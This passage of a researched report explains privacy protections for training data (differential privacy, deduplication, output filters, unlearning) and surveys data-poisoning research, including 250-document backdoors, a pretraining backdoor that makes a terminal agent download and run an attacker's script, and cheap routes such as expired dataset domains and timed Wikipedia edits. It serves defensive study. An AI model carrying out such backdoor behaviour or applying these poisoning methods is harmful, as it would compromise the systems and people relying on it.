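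Among the fine-tuning methods, LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, generally gave the best balance of privacy and quality. On computer code with ε = 8, LoRA and full fine-tuning produced equally good models, but the attack's AUC was 0.60 for LoRA and 0.83 for full fine-tuning. LoRA trained about 1 million parameters instead of 1 billion, so by the calculation above, the same noise multiplier produces about a thirtieth as much total noise.

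Dropping unusual records during training can also reduce measured leakage without changing ε. Modi and colleagues dropped the most unusual records in each class, up to 10% of the dataset, and proved that this does not weaken the guarantee. In most of their audits the measured ε fell to nearly zero, and accuracy usually fell by 1.5 percentage points or less. But the unusual records may include most of what a model could learn about a small group of customers, so the bank would need to check how well the model works for that group.

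### The price in accuracy and computing

Differential privacy reduces accuracy only slightly on easy tasks. In Modi and colleagues' experiments, a classifier of handwritten digits was 97.4% accurate at ε = 2 and 98.6% accurate at ε = 10. The reduction is larger on harder tasks. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, they cite earlier results of about 60% at ε = 1 and just over 80% at ε = 8, compared with more than 99% for the best models without differential privacy.

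VaultGemma shows how much differential privacy can reduce a language model's performance. The table compares it with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. All figures are percentages.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
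| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and McKenna say VaultGemma is about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier. Differential privacy accounts for only part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because Gemma 3 also had a newer design and training recipe.

Google trained VaultGemma on 2,048 of its TPU chips. The training batches add up to about 53 trillion tokens, or roughly four passes over a dataset of 13 trillion. That total is more than three times what Meta used for Llama 3, even though VaultGemma is a very small model.

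In return, Google found no memorisation, either exact or approximate, when it applied the known-prefix test described earlier to about a million training samples. Every version of Gemma without differential privacy had memorised a detectable amount of its training data.

The guarantee itself causes part of the large loss on general knowledge, because DP-SGD suppresses details that appear only once, whether they are private or useful. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that the models tend to make up facts to fill the gaps. They asked models to write Wikipedia-style articles and used software to measure what share of the claims the real article supported. On science topics, the share was 39.5% for VaultGemma and 50.4% for Gemma 3. It was 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B, which trained on the same mixture of data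 as VaultGemma but has twice as many parameters.

Ramesh and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles:

| Model | Supported claims, AI topics | Supported claims, science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned without differential privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |

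Private fine-tuning kept about a third of the improvement on science topics. On AI topics, most of which were new to the model, it kept a fifth at ε = 16 and none at ε = 8. Human reviewers also found more unsupported claims in the privately trained model's articles. Standard quality measures can miss this problem. The private models often predicted the text of the science articles better, even though they got more facts wrong.

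In a smaller experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes over the data. With differential privacy at ε = 13 or below, it did not learn even facts that appeared 60 times per pass. The experiment used only five facts at each frequency, so the exact thresholds are uncertain. A bank can probably use differential privacy if it wants its model to learn a writing style or a general pattern of repayment. If it wants the model to recall the terms of a particular product, it should let the model look them up instead.

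Researchers were still working on these drawbacks in 2026. *DP-SelFT* (2026) describes the gap between private and ordinary fine-tuning as substantial, even with methods such as LoRA. Google has also turned to fine-tuning. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) presents the software library behind VaultGemma as a tool for companies that want to fine-tune models on their own data.

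For most companies, private fine-tuning is the realistic option because someone else did the pretraining. It protects only the fine-tuning data, so it would protect the bank's customers but not people whose details were on the web. When Marek and colleagues privately fine-tuned Pythia, the model kept nearly all the pretraining text it had memorised under most methods. The limit on each record's influence also applies to poisoned records, which a later section covers.

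### Removing duplicates and identifiers

Deduplication, which removes repeated text before training, takes little compute and works well because repetition is one of the main causes of memorisation. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 experiment by Lee and colleagues in which models trained on the original data produced ten times as much memorised text as models trained on deduplicated data. It also cites evidence that memorisation rises faster than the number of copies, so removing the most heavily repeated passages should help most.

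Deduplication only lowers the observed rate. The experiment on GPT-Neo described earlier extracted about half of a set of sequences that each appeared once in the training data, and software that looks for exact copies will miss two letters that differ only in the date. But deduplication works well alongside differential privacy. If it had cut a text from seven copies to one, VaultGemma's guarantee for that text would have been ε = 2 instead of 14.

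Removing personal identifiers means deleting names, account numbers and addresses, or replacing them with placeholders. A model cannot memorise an account number that was never in its training data, but finding every identifier is difficult. If the bank's files contained 500,000 names and its software found 99% of them, it would miss 5,000. Other details left in the files can also identify someone, as the previous section noted. Ramesh and colleagues argue that simple anonymisation gives insufficient protection, citing three studies from 2024.

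Google filtered certain personal information out of the training data for its Gemma 2 models and still found that they had memorised some text. It counted memorised text of all kinds, so the result doesn't show how much personal information got past the filter. Removing identifiers lowers the risk but doesn't guarantee that the remaining text is anonymous.

### Filtering the output

An output filter compares the model's answer with the training data and blocks it if they match. This can stop the simplest kind of extraction, in which the model repeats a passage word for word. Xiong and colleagues describe how models also produce near copies, with small changes in wording or structure. An exact filter would let these through. A user could also try to avoid a match by asking for the text in capitals or in another language. A looser filter catches more of these altered copies but also blocks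 more harmless answers.

Filters have other weaknesses. A filter needs a searchable copy of the sensitive data, which must also be protected. If it blocks only text that matches the training data, a blocked answer confirms that the text was in that data, so an attacker can use the filter for membership inference. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filter.

Hiding part of the output has similar problems. A defence called HAMP trains a classifier to be less confident and then replaces its confidence scores, leaving only the predicted label intact. Modi and colleagues reproduced an attack that ignores the scores and instead measures how often the classifier correctly labels 18 slightly shifted or mirrored versions of a picture. Against HAMP, the attack caught 28.5% of the planted, mislabelled pictures at a false positive rate of 0.1%. It caught 0.95% when they instead dropped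 unusual records during training. Output filters and similar defences reduce the success of the attacks they were designed to stop, but a new attack can undo much of the benefit.

### Synthetic data

A company can also train a model on its private records, use that model to generate artificial ones, and share only those. The artificial records describe nobody in particular, but the model may have memorised real people's details.

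Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, tested how much a model's synthetic text reveals about its training data. They planted 3,000 canaries (test texts) in the Enron emails, ten times each, and fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B on the emails without differential privacy. The model then wrote 100,000 synthetic emails. To look for traces of the canaries, the researchers trained a second model on the synthetic emails and checked whether it gave the canaries a higher probability than similar texts they had held back.

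The second model could distinguish many of the canaries, and could complete some when given their first 50 tokens. A search for copied phrases would have missed much of this leakage, because a record can slightly change the wording of thousands of synthetic emails without appearing in any of them. Attacks on the synthetic emails were still much less successful than attacks on the fine-tuned model itself. Each canary also had ten copies, more than most customer records would have.

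Releasing synthetic data in place of the model therefore lowers the risk but does not guarantee privacy by itself. If the company trains the first model with differential privacy, the guarantee also covers everything the model generates, because post-processing preserves it. The company can then share the synthetic records freely at the same ε, though they lose rare facts just as the model does. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a clean audit is not enough to call a model private. Some of their canaries leaked from models trained with differential privacy, even though audits with every older type of canary had found no significant leakage.

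### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning tries to remove a record's influence after training, for example when a customer asks a bank to delete their data. Exact unlearning retrains the model without the record. This guarantees that the record has no influence on the new model, but retraining a large language model for every request would be far too expensive. Approximate unlearning instead adjusts the existing model's parameters. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step to raise the model's loss on the unwanted text. Other methods also train on text the model should keep, to limit the damage to the rest of what it has learned.

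Someone who has the weights from before and after approximate unlearning can often recover the deleted text. *TRACE* (2026) describes an attack that needs no other information about it:

1. Compare the numbers that represent each token in the two models. Tokens in the deleted text have changed, which gives a short list of words to work with.
2. Start with listed tokens that could begin a sentence, and extend each one with every token on the list.
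3. Keep the candidates that the old model predicts well and the new model predicts badly.
4. Repeat until the sentences are complete.

On one standard benchmark, the attack recovered 61% to 96% of the deleted samples word for word, depending on the model and which of six unlearning methods the researchers used. A version of the search that looked only for fluent text recovered 0% to 48%. The models had been fine-tuned on the text shortly before, so the rates might be lower for text from pretraining.

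An attacker with the old weights could already have tried to extract the text from them. By comparing the old and new versions, the attacker also learns which text somebody wanted removed. This risk is most serious for models with public weights, because people who downloaded the first version can keep it when the developer releases the second. Companies that keep their weights private often store old versions to undo faulty updates, and these stored versions need as much protection as the deleted data.

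Other tests suggest that approximate methods often leave a lot behind even in the new model. Ribero (2026), in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*, reports a Google study that compared unlearned models with models retrained from scratch. None of the approximate methods produced a model that was statistically indistinguishable from a retrained one. That standard is too strict to be useful, because a model retrained with a different batch size also failed it. The researchers then tested whether each unlearned model was closer to a retrained model or to the original. Only one approximate method, which trains the model on random labels for the unwanted data, produced a model closer to the retrained one. Three others failed, including further fine-tuning and pruning, which removes some of the parameters. Ribero notes that the study used simplified versions of these methods, so it can't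 be used to rank them.

Approximate unlearning of this kind makes a model less likely to repeat a text, but does not prove that the text is gone. Some newer methods do come with a proof, including one that returns to an earlier saved version of the model and continues training without the deleted data. Differential privacy also reduces the need for unlearning, because with a small ε the model is already close to one that never trained on the record, although this may not satisfy a legal order to delete it.

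Exact unlearning is often practical for a fine-tuned model. If the bank keeps the base model and its fine-tuning files, it can delete a customer's file and repeat the fine-tuning, perhaps once a month for all the requests it has received. It would also have to delete the old versions of the model and any synthetic records they had generated. If the customer's details were also in the pretraining data, only the developer of the base model could retrain without them.

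## How a small amount of manipulated data changes a model

The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends mainly on the goal. Making a model worse at everything requires poisoning a sizeable share of its training data. Planting a behaviour that appears only after a trigger can take a few hundred documents, and in experiments so far that number has hardly grown with the size of the dataset.

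### What the attacker wants

Some attackers want to lower a model's overall quality, for example by filling its training data with random text. This is hard to hide because developers routinely measure quality. A subtler attack changes a belief or preference the model expresses, for example by making a chatbot recommend one car maker over another whenever someone asks for a comparison. A developer who never tests that topic won't notice. A backdoor is even harder to notice, because the model behaves normally until the attacker's trigger appears in its input.

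*Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) describes a backdoored dataset as one that teaches two tasks at once, the developer's own and a hidden one. The attacker's problem can therefore take the form of an optimisation. Let D_c be the clean data and D_p the poisoned examples. The developer trains on both:

θ* = argmin_θ L(D_c ∪ D_p; θ)

The attacker picks the poisoned examples to

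maximise S(θ*)  subject to  |D_p| ≤ n  and  Q(θ*) ≥ Q(θ_c) − τ

S is the attacker's measure of success, such as the share of triggered inputs that produce the planted behaviour, and n is the number of examples the attacker can add. Q measures how well the model does on everything else. θ_c is the model trained on the clean data alone, and τ is a drop in quality too small for the developer to notice. An attacker who only wants to ruin the model leaves out the condition on Q and uses the loss on clean data as S.

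To solve this exactly, the attacker would have to train a new model for every set of examples they consider. Someone who plants text on the web can't train that many models and doesn't know what the clean training data contains. In practice, attackers write examples that show or describe the behaviour they want and rely on training to teach the model that behaviour.

### From flipped labels to triggers

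Early attacks targeted small classifiers. In 2012, for example, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov poisoned support vector machines, an older type of classifier. The simplest method is label flipping, which gives ordinary examples the wrong label. Anyone who checks the labels can catch it.

Clean-label attacks avoid this problem. In a typical attack on an image classifier, the attacker takes a correctly labelled photo of a dog and alters its pixels slightly. People still see a dog, but the model's internal representation of the photo resembles its representation of a particular photo of a fish. After training on the altered photo, the model is likely to classify the fish photo as a dog.

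A modern version of label flipping targets the post-training of chatbots, which often uses pairs of answers with the better one marked. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers swapped the marks whenever the prompt contained a trigger. The model that scores answers then learns to score the worse answer higher when the trigger is present.

A simplified example shows why an attacker needs far fewer poisoned examples when they contain a trigger. Suppose the bank's data contains 90 applicants with similar finances, all of whom defaulted, and an attacker adds ten more like them marked as repaid. A model that learned the frequencies exactly would now give such applicants a 10% chance of repaying. With 990 honest records instead of 90, the chance would be 1%, so the attack gets weaker as the dataset grows. Now suppose the ten fake applications also contain a phrase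 that no honest application uses. Every example with the phrase is then marked as repaid, and adding honest records doesn't weaken that pattern because none of them contain the phrase.

### 250 documents

Researchers studying pretraining used to assume that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that means 260 million poisoned tokens, which few attackers could plant.

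In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions into the training data for each of these eight set-ups. They ran every combination three times with different random seeds, producing 72 models.

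Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeds if the model writes gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues gave each model 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable a text is) of the outputs. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

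With 250 documents, the attack worked at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. With 100 documents, it failed at every size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, a tiny share of the training data:

| Parameters | Training tokens (standard amount) | Share that was poison |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
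| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Souly and colleagues tested only three amounts, so the true minimum could be anywhere between 100 and 250 documents, and it might rise with model size within that range. But the backdoor appeared at a similar point in training in every model, after a similar number of poisoned documents, so the minimum is unlikely to grow much up to 13 billion parameters. It is an extrapolation to assume that the number stays constant for the much larger models that leading developers sell.

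In a second experiment, the trigger made the model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and continued its training on data that was between 0.1% and 5% poisoned. Success again depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had trained on, not their share of the data. Packing many of them into the same batch made each one less effective. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. An attacker whose documents end up scattered through a huge corpus gets this spacing without extra effort.

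*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) offers a possible mechanism, worked out exactly for a single artificial neuron. If the neuron can't adapt to the trigger, the trigger strength needed for a successful attack scales as π^(−1/2), where π is the poisoned share of the data. If the neuron can learn to detect the trigger, the required strength scales as π^(−1/4). When the poisoned share falls by a factor of 10,000, the trigger has to be 100 times stronger in the first case but 10 times stronger in the second. Diluting the poisoned data is therefore much less effective when the neuron can learn the trigger, although it still has some effect in this model. A network with billions of parameters may behave differently.

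### How the number varies

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They then used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. It worked more than 80% of the time with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, even though they made up less than 0.1% of the largest dataset.

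Souly and colleagues fitted formulas to these results, which suggest that the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. By that rule, a dataset 100 times larger requires only a few more. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit about as well. Either way, a bank with 100,000 loan files can't rely on the size of its dataset to protect it.

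The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on training settings. On a dataset of 1,000 examples, the German backdoor needed 90 poisoned examples at the lowest learning rate tested and 20 at a rate 16 times higher. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* reports a number in the same range for a backdoor that makes a model give harmful answers. Poisoning 90 of the 24,500 training examples (2% of the 4,500 refusal examples) made the backdoor work more than 90% of the time.

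More demanding behaviours require more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs intended to make an agent with 4 billion parameters secretly call a software tool. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% attack success rate, even when those examples made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. This supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but the number needed was at least ten times higher than for the German backdoor on GPT-3.5. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a weaker test of dilution than Souly and colleagues' experiments, where it varied a hundredfold.

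Complicated triggers require even more poisoned examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested triggers made of up to ten different strings, all of which had to appear together to activate the backdoor. With nine strings, some models had not learned the rule accurately after 10,000 poisoned examples, and with ten strings most had not.

Clean data can help the attacker. In the *SilentCall* experiments, clean examples taught the agent to behave normally when the trigger was absent, and the backdoor was no longer hidden when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can even strengthen its effect.

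Attacks without a narrow trigger seem less efficient. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) compared several attacks on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. One backdoor attack, which relies on a trigger, succeeded 64% to 72% of the time with 1% of the data poisoned. An attack meant to insert chosen content into ordinary answers succeeded 4% to 7.4% of the time with 10% poisoned.

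### Lowering overall quality

General damage follows a different rule, in which the share of poison does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on different shares of poison and compared each with an identical model trained on clean text. They measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, and found that it roughly follows a power law:

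Δ = P_poisoned / P_clean − 1 ≈ C ε^a

Here ε is the share of tokens that are poison, and C and a are constants fitted to each model. Halving the poison halves the damage if a is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if a is 2.

Simple theory predicts that the exponent a is 2. A small amount of poisoned data moves the parameters a distance proportional to ε. Because the loss on clean data is almost flat near its minimum, this movement raises that loss only in proportion to the square of the distance. However, the measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and during training.

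Halder and colleagues trace this to rare examples. In their simplified model, much of the useful information comes from a few extreme data points, and the training procedure caps the influence of any one point. A low cap limits the effect of the poison but also loses useful information from the rare points. The best cap depends on the amount of poison, ε, so the damage grows as a power of ε that can be fractional. If q describes how quickly extreme points become rarer (a lower q means more of them), the exponent is q/(q + 2) when data is scarce relative to the number of dimensions, and 2 − 2/q when it is plentiful. With q = 2, the exponents are 0.5 and 1, so cutting the poison to a hundredth would reduce the damage to a tenth when data is scarce and to a hundredth when it is plentiful. Limited training time might act like the cap in a real language model, but Halder and colleagues present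 this as a hypothesis.

The power law does not describe backdoors, even though the poisoned texts in these experiments contained a trigger followed by gibberish or a French translation. Halder and colleagues tested the models on clean text without the trigger, where a perfect backdoor would have no effect. They also used larger shares of poison than researchers who study backdoors. Under the power law, a fixed number of poisoned documents does less damage as the dataset grows. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the backdoor worked equally well in the largest and smallest models, although the poison's share of the data was about 22 times smaller for the largest. An attacker who plants text on the web is therefore much more likely to create a backdoor in a large model than to ruin it.

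### What clean training removes

A backdoor can weaken as developers continue training the model on clean data. When Souly and colleagues continued to train their Pythia models on clean text, the German backdoor faded slowly. Its speed depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier batches, but they found no clear pattern. Some models had also reacted to phrases that resembled the trigger. Clean training quickly removed this side effect, which makes the remaining backdoor harder to find by accident. In fine-tuning, a backdoor planted at the start had almost vanished after 100,000 clean examples.

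Training aimed at the planted behaviour worked much faster. Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. A hundred such examples cut the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it close to zero on Pythia. The developer has to know what the backdoor does, but not what triggers it. Ordinary safety training already teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so it may remove a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers. This fits a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, in which backdoors of that kind mostly disappeared during post-training while backdoors that produce gibberish survived.

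Souly and colleagues showed that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor a model that had only been pretrained. They did not show that the backdoor would survive the further training that turns such a model into an assistant.

### A backdoor that runs commands

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a dangerous backdoor can survive post-training. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then post-trained each model on only clean data to make it an agent that types commands into a computer's terminal. The post-training consisted of imitating good answers, learning from pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on terminal tasks that a program can check.

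The planted behaviour was to run a command that downloads and executes a script from the attacker's server. The attacker can replace the script at any time, so the same command can serve many purposes.

Hu and colleagues tried two kinds of trigger. One was a string of rare characters, which the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name. People at that company would type such paths during normal work, so the attacker would not have to do anything after the poisoning.

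Hu and colleagues report that the attack with the file-path trigger had a success rate of 92.7% on the largest agent. A request counted as a success if the agent produced the command in at least one of 32 tries. In a single try, the success rate averaged 50.9%, ranging from 37.2% to 61.8% across three training runs. The table shows both measures after all post-training.

| Parameters | File path, any of 32 tries | File path, single try | Rare string, any of 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
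|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues argue for the 32-try measure because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an attacker who wants to get into a company by any route, but the single-try rate is a better guide to the risk of one request. Repeated tries also help less than they would if every try had the same independent chance of success. At 10.9% per try, the average for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 32 such tries would succeed about 97.5% of the time. The measured figure was 51.9%, so the successes were concentrated in certain requests and certain training runs.

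The backdoor was well hidden. The poisoned agents never produced the command on a standard set of clean terminal tasks. They produced it in at most 0.06% of tries on a second set, made by removing the rare string from the test requests. Poisoned and clean models also scored almost the same on general benchmarks (58.5% and 58.3% for the largest size).

Clean post-training made the backdoor work more often. Right after pretraining, the largest model produced the command within 32 tries for 30.2% of requests, and this rose to 92.0% after the first stage of post-training. Hu and colleagues explain that the rate was lower at first because the base model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test. The two later stages hardly changed the rate. A developer who tested only the base model could therefore badly underestimate the threat.

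The style of the poisoned documents made a large difference. Some imitated conversations in which an agent sees the trigger and runs the command. Others stated the connection between the trigger and the command as fact, in the style of ordinary technical writing. With the file-path trigger, the largest agent's 32-try rate was 3.2% for the imitated conversations and 92.7% for the factual statements. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training easily overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way but does not correct a false belief about what a situation requires. They did not test this explanation directly.

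### How much poison the command needed

A share of 0.1% in this experiment means about 100 million tokens, or around 500,000 short documents. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts on the largest model, using the rare string and a single training run for each amount:

| Poisoned documents | Tokens of poison | Any of 32 tries | Single try |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 500,000 | 100 million | 20.0% | 3.96% |
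| 50,000 | 10 million | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 2,500 | 500,000 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The smallest amount in the table is close to the 420,000 tokens that Souly and colleagues used, but spread over ten times as many documents. With about this much text, the gibberish backdoor worked reliably, while the command appeared about once in 1,400 tries. The effect would be of little use to most attackers, but it is probably real, because this model never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger, and a second test with the trigger in a random position gave a similar rate (1.7% within 32 tries).

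With 250 documents, the command never appeared at any of the three sizes. Those documents contained only about 50,000 tokens, an eighth of what Souly and colleagues used, so this finding doesn't contradict theirs. It shows that their figure of 250 applies to a particular kind of document and a simple behaviour, measured before post-training.

### Are larger models harder to poison?

Hu and colleagues conclude that attacks get stronger as models grow. Their evidence is good for the file-path trigger between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, where the larger model's weakest run (87.9% within 32 tries) exceeded the smaller model's strongest (83.5%). The evidence is less clear in a separate experiment with the rare string, where each model was trained once, on a corpus suited to its size that included 50,000 poisoned documents. The rate within 32 tries was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the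 middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Results vary too much between training runs for these figures to refute the trend, but they do not support it.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite for a planted preference. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on short texts that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Models trained without these texts did so a little over half the time.

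Pretraining on data with 0.1% poison raised this rate by 18.6 percentage points in the smallest model and 19.0 in the largest. Clean instruction tuning reduced the increase to 7.4 points in the smallest model, about 40% of the original effect, and to 2.6 points in the largest, about 14%. When the planted texts had no question-and-answer labels, which would make them harder to filter out, no effect remained in the largest model after tuning.

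Differences in the amount of poison do not explain the disagreement. Hu and colleagues gave all their models the same number of poisoned tokens in the main experiment. Graf and colleagues kept the poisoned share constant and used more training text for larger models, so their largest model was trained on about 20 times as much poison as the smallest, yet it kept less of the preference.

The same difference does cast doubt on another apparent effect of model size. With 0.001% poison and no instruction tuning, the largest model shifted by 11.2 points and the smallest by 3.0, but the largest had again seen 20 times as much poison. Among models that saw similar numbers of poisoned tokens, the effect mostly disappears. The 65-million-parameter and 709-million-parameter models each saw about 270,000 poisoned tokens in one of their runs, and shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points. In another pair of runs,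 with between 500,000 and 600,000 poisoned tokens each, the 150-million-parameter model shifted by 16.0 points and the 1.3-billion-parameter model by 11.2.

The choice of measure doesn't explain the disagreement either. Hu and colleagues get higher rates by counting any success in 32 tries, but their single-try rates also rise with model size. Graf and colleagues compare probabilities, which can reveal a shift too small to change any answer, yet they still found little effect left in the larger models.

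The attackers' goals are a more likely explanation. Clean text contains plenty of information about Citroën and Renault, so a model that learns more from clean data has more to counter the planted preference. Clean text contains little or nothing about what an agent should do when it sees the trigger, and a larger model may be better at retaining a rare rule. The variety of texts could also matter. Graf and colleagues used only 40 different texts in each experiment, each about 50 tokens long, so at the highest rate their largest model saw every text roughly 26,000 times. Hu and colleagues spread their documents over 10,000 topics. Neither study tested these explanations, and their model sizes overlap only between 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters.

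Other research mostly suggests that size does not protect models against backdoors. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bowen and colleagues that found larger models more susceptible to poisoning, and one by Hubinger and colleagues that found backdoors more likely to persist in larger models. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* found no clear trend with size between 1 and 4 billion parameters. To separate the effects of size and the attacker's goal, researchers would have to plant both a preference and a backdoor in the same models, with equal amounts of poisoned data and several training runs at each size.

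## How manipulated data reaches a model before and after training

An attacker who can't break into a developer's systems can still influence the training data, because most of it comes from outside. Developers download web pages, use other people's datasets and models, and record what AI agents do. After training, an attacker can manipulate the model through its input data.

### Buying the address of a picture

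Some of the largest image datasets are lists of web addresses rather than collections of images. LAION-5B, from the non-profit organisation LAION, has five billion addresses with a caption for each. Anyone who wants to train on it has to download the pictures from the original websites, possibly years after LAION made the list. By then, some of the websites' domain names have expired, and anyone can buy one and put different pictures at the same addresses.

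Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call this split-view poisoning, because the person who trains on the dataset gets different content than the person who compiled it saw. They found ten popular datasets vulnerable. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Older datasets were generally more exposed, but COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it came out. Collecting it had taken nearly a year, and by then 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

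The buyer can replace the pictures but not the captions, which stay in the published list. To test whether replacing only the pictures is enough, the researchers chose images in LAION-400M that had suitable captions and were on domains they could have bought for $1,000. They replaced 1,000 of these images (0.00025% of the dataset) in their own copy and trained a model on it. The model then gave a chosen picture the wrong label in 60% of trials. A second attack, meant to make a safety filter flag a chosen picture as indecent, worked more than 90% of the time.

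An attack like this affects only people who download the dataset after the attacker buys the domains. To find out how many do, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests without serving any images. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

The remedy is to publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. The downloading program computes the hash of each image it receives and discards any image that doesn't match. After the researchers' warning, hashes were added to six datasets, including LAION-400M. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to the most popular download tool. However, three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

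One reason may be that strict hash checks can discard a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Most of the others had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing. A strict check would have discarded about 60% of the images still available.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

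Developers train models on snapshots of the whole of Wikipedia. A malicious edit that gets into a snapshot stays there, even though volunteers usually undo vandalism on the live page within minutes. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning" for timing an edit to get into a snapshot.

At the time of the study, English Wikipedia made snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month. Its software went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, taking nearly a day. An attacker could therefore predict when it would reach a particular article from the previous snapshot:

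tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev)

Here t₀ is when the new snapshot starts, and the term in brackets is how long the previous snapshot took to reach article i. If that was six hours, the attacker makes the edit a little less than six hours after the new snapshot starts. Most predictions were accurate to within about half an hour. About a third of the edits that volunteers undid had stayed up for more than an hour.

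Carlini and colleagues estimate that at least 6.5% of such edits would get into the snapshot. They made no edits, and they counted doubtful cases as failures. At that rate, poisoning 250 articles would take about 3,800 edits, and Wikipedia would probably block the accounts long before then. An attacker targeting a few specific articles could keep trying and would have a better chance. Smaller Wikipedias are often easier targets because their snapshots are more predictable. Of 35 other languages, 22 were more vulnerable than English, with estimates as high as 25.3%. Models for those languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

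Wikipedia could snapshot its articles in random order over 24 hours, which would protect about 90% of them from a single badly timed edit. It could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections trusted moderators make in that time. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem, but the paper does not report any change to the procedure.

### Commenting on other people's pages

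Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open pretraining dataset. Most of the rest comes from ordinary websites, many of which let visitors post comments. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a planted comment would end up in the training data. They multiplied the probabilities of three steps:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

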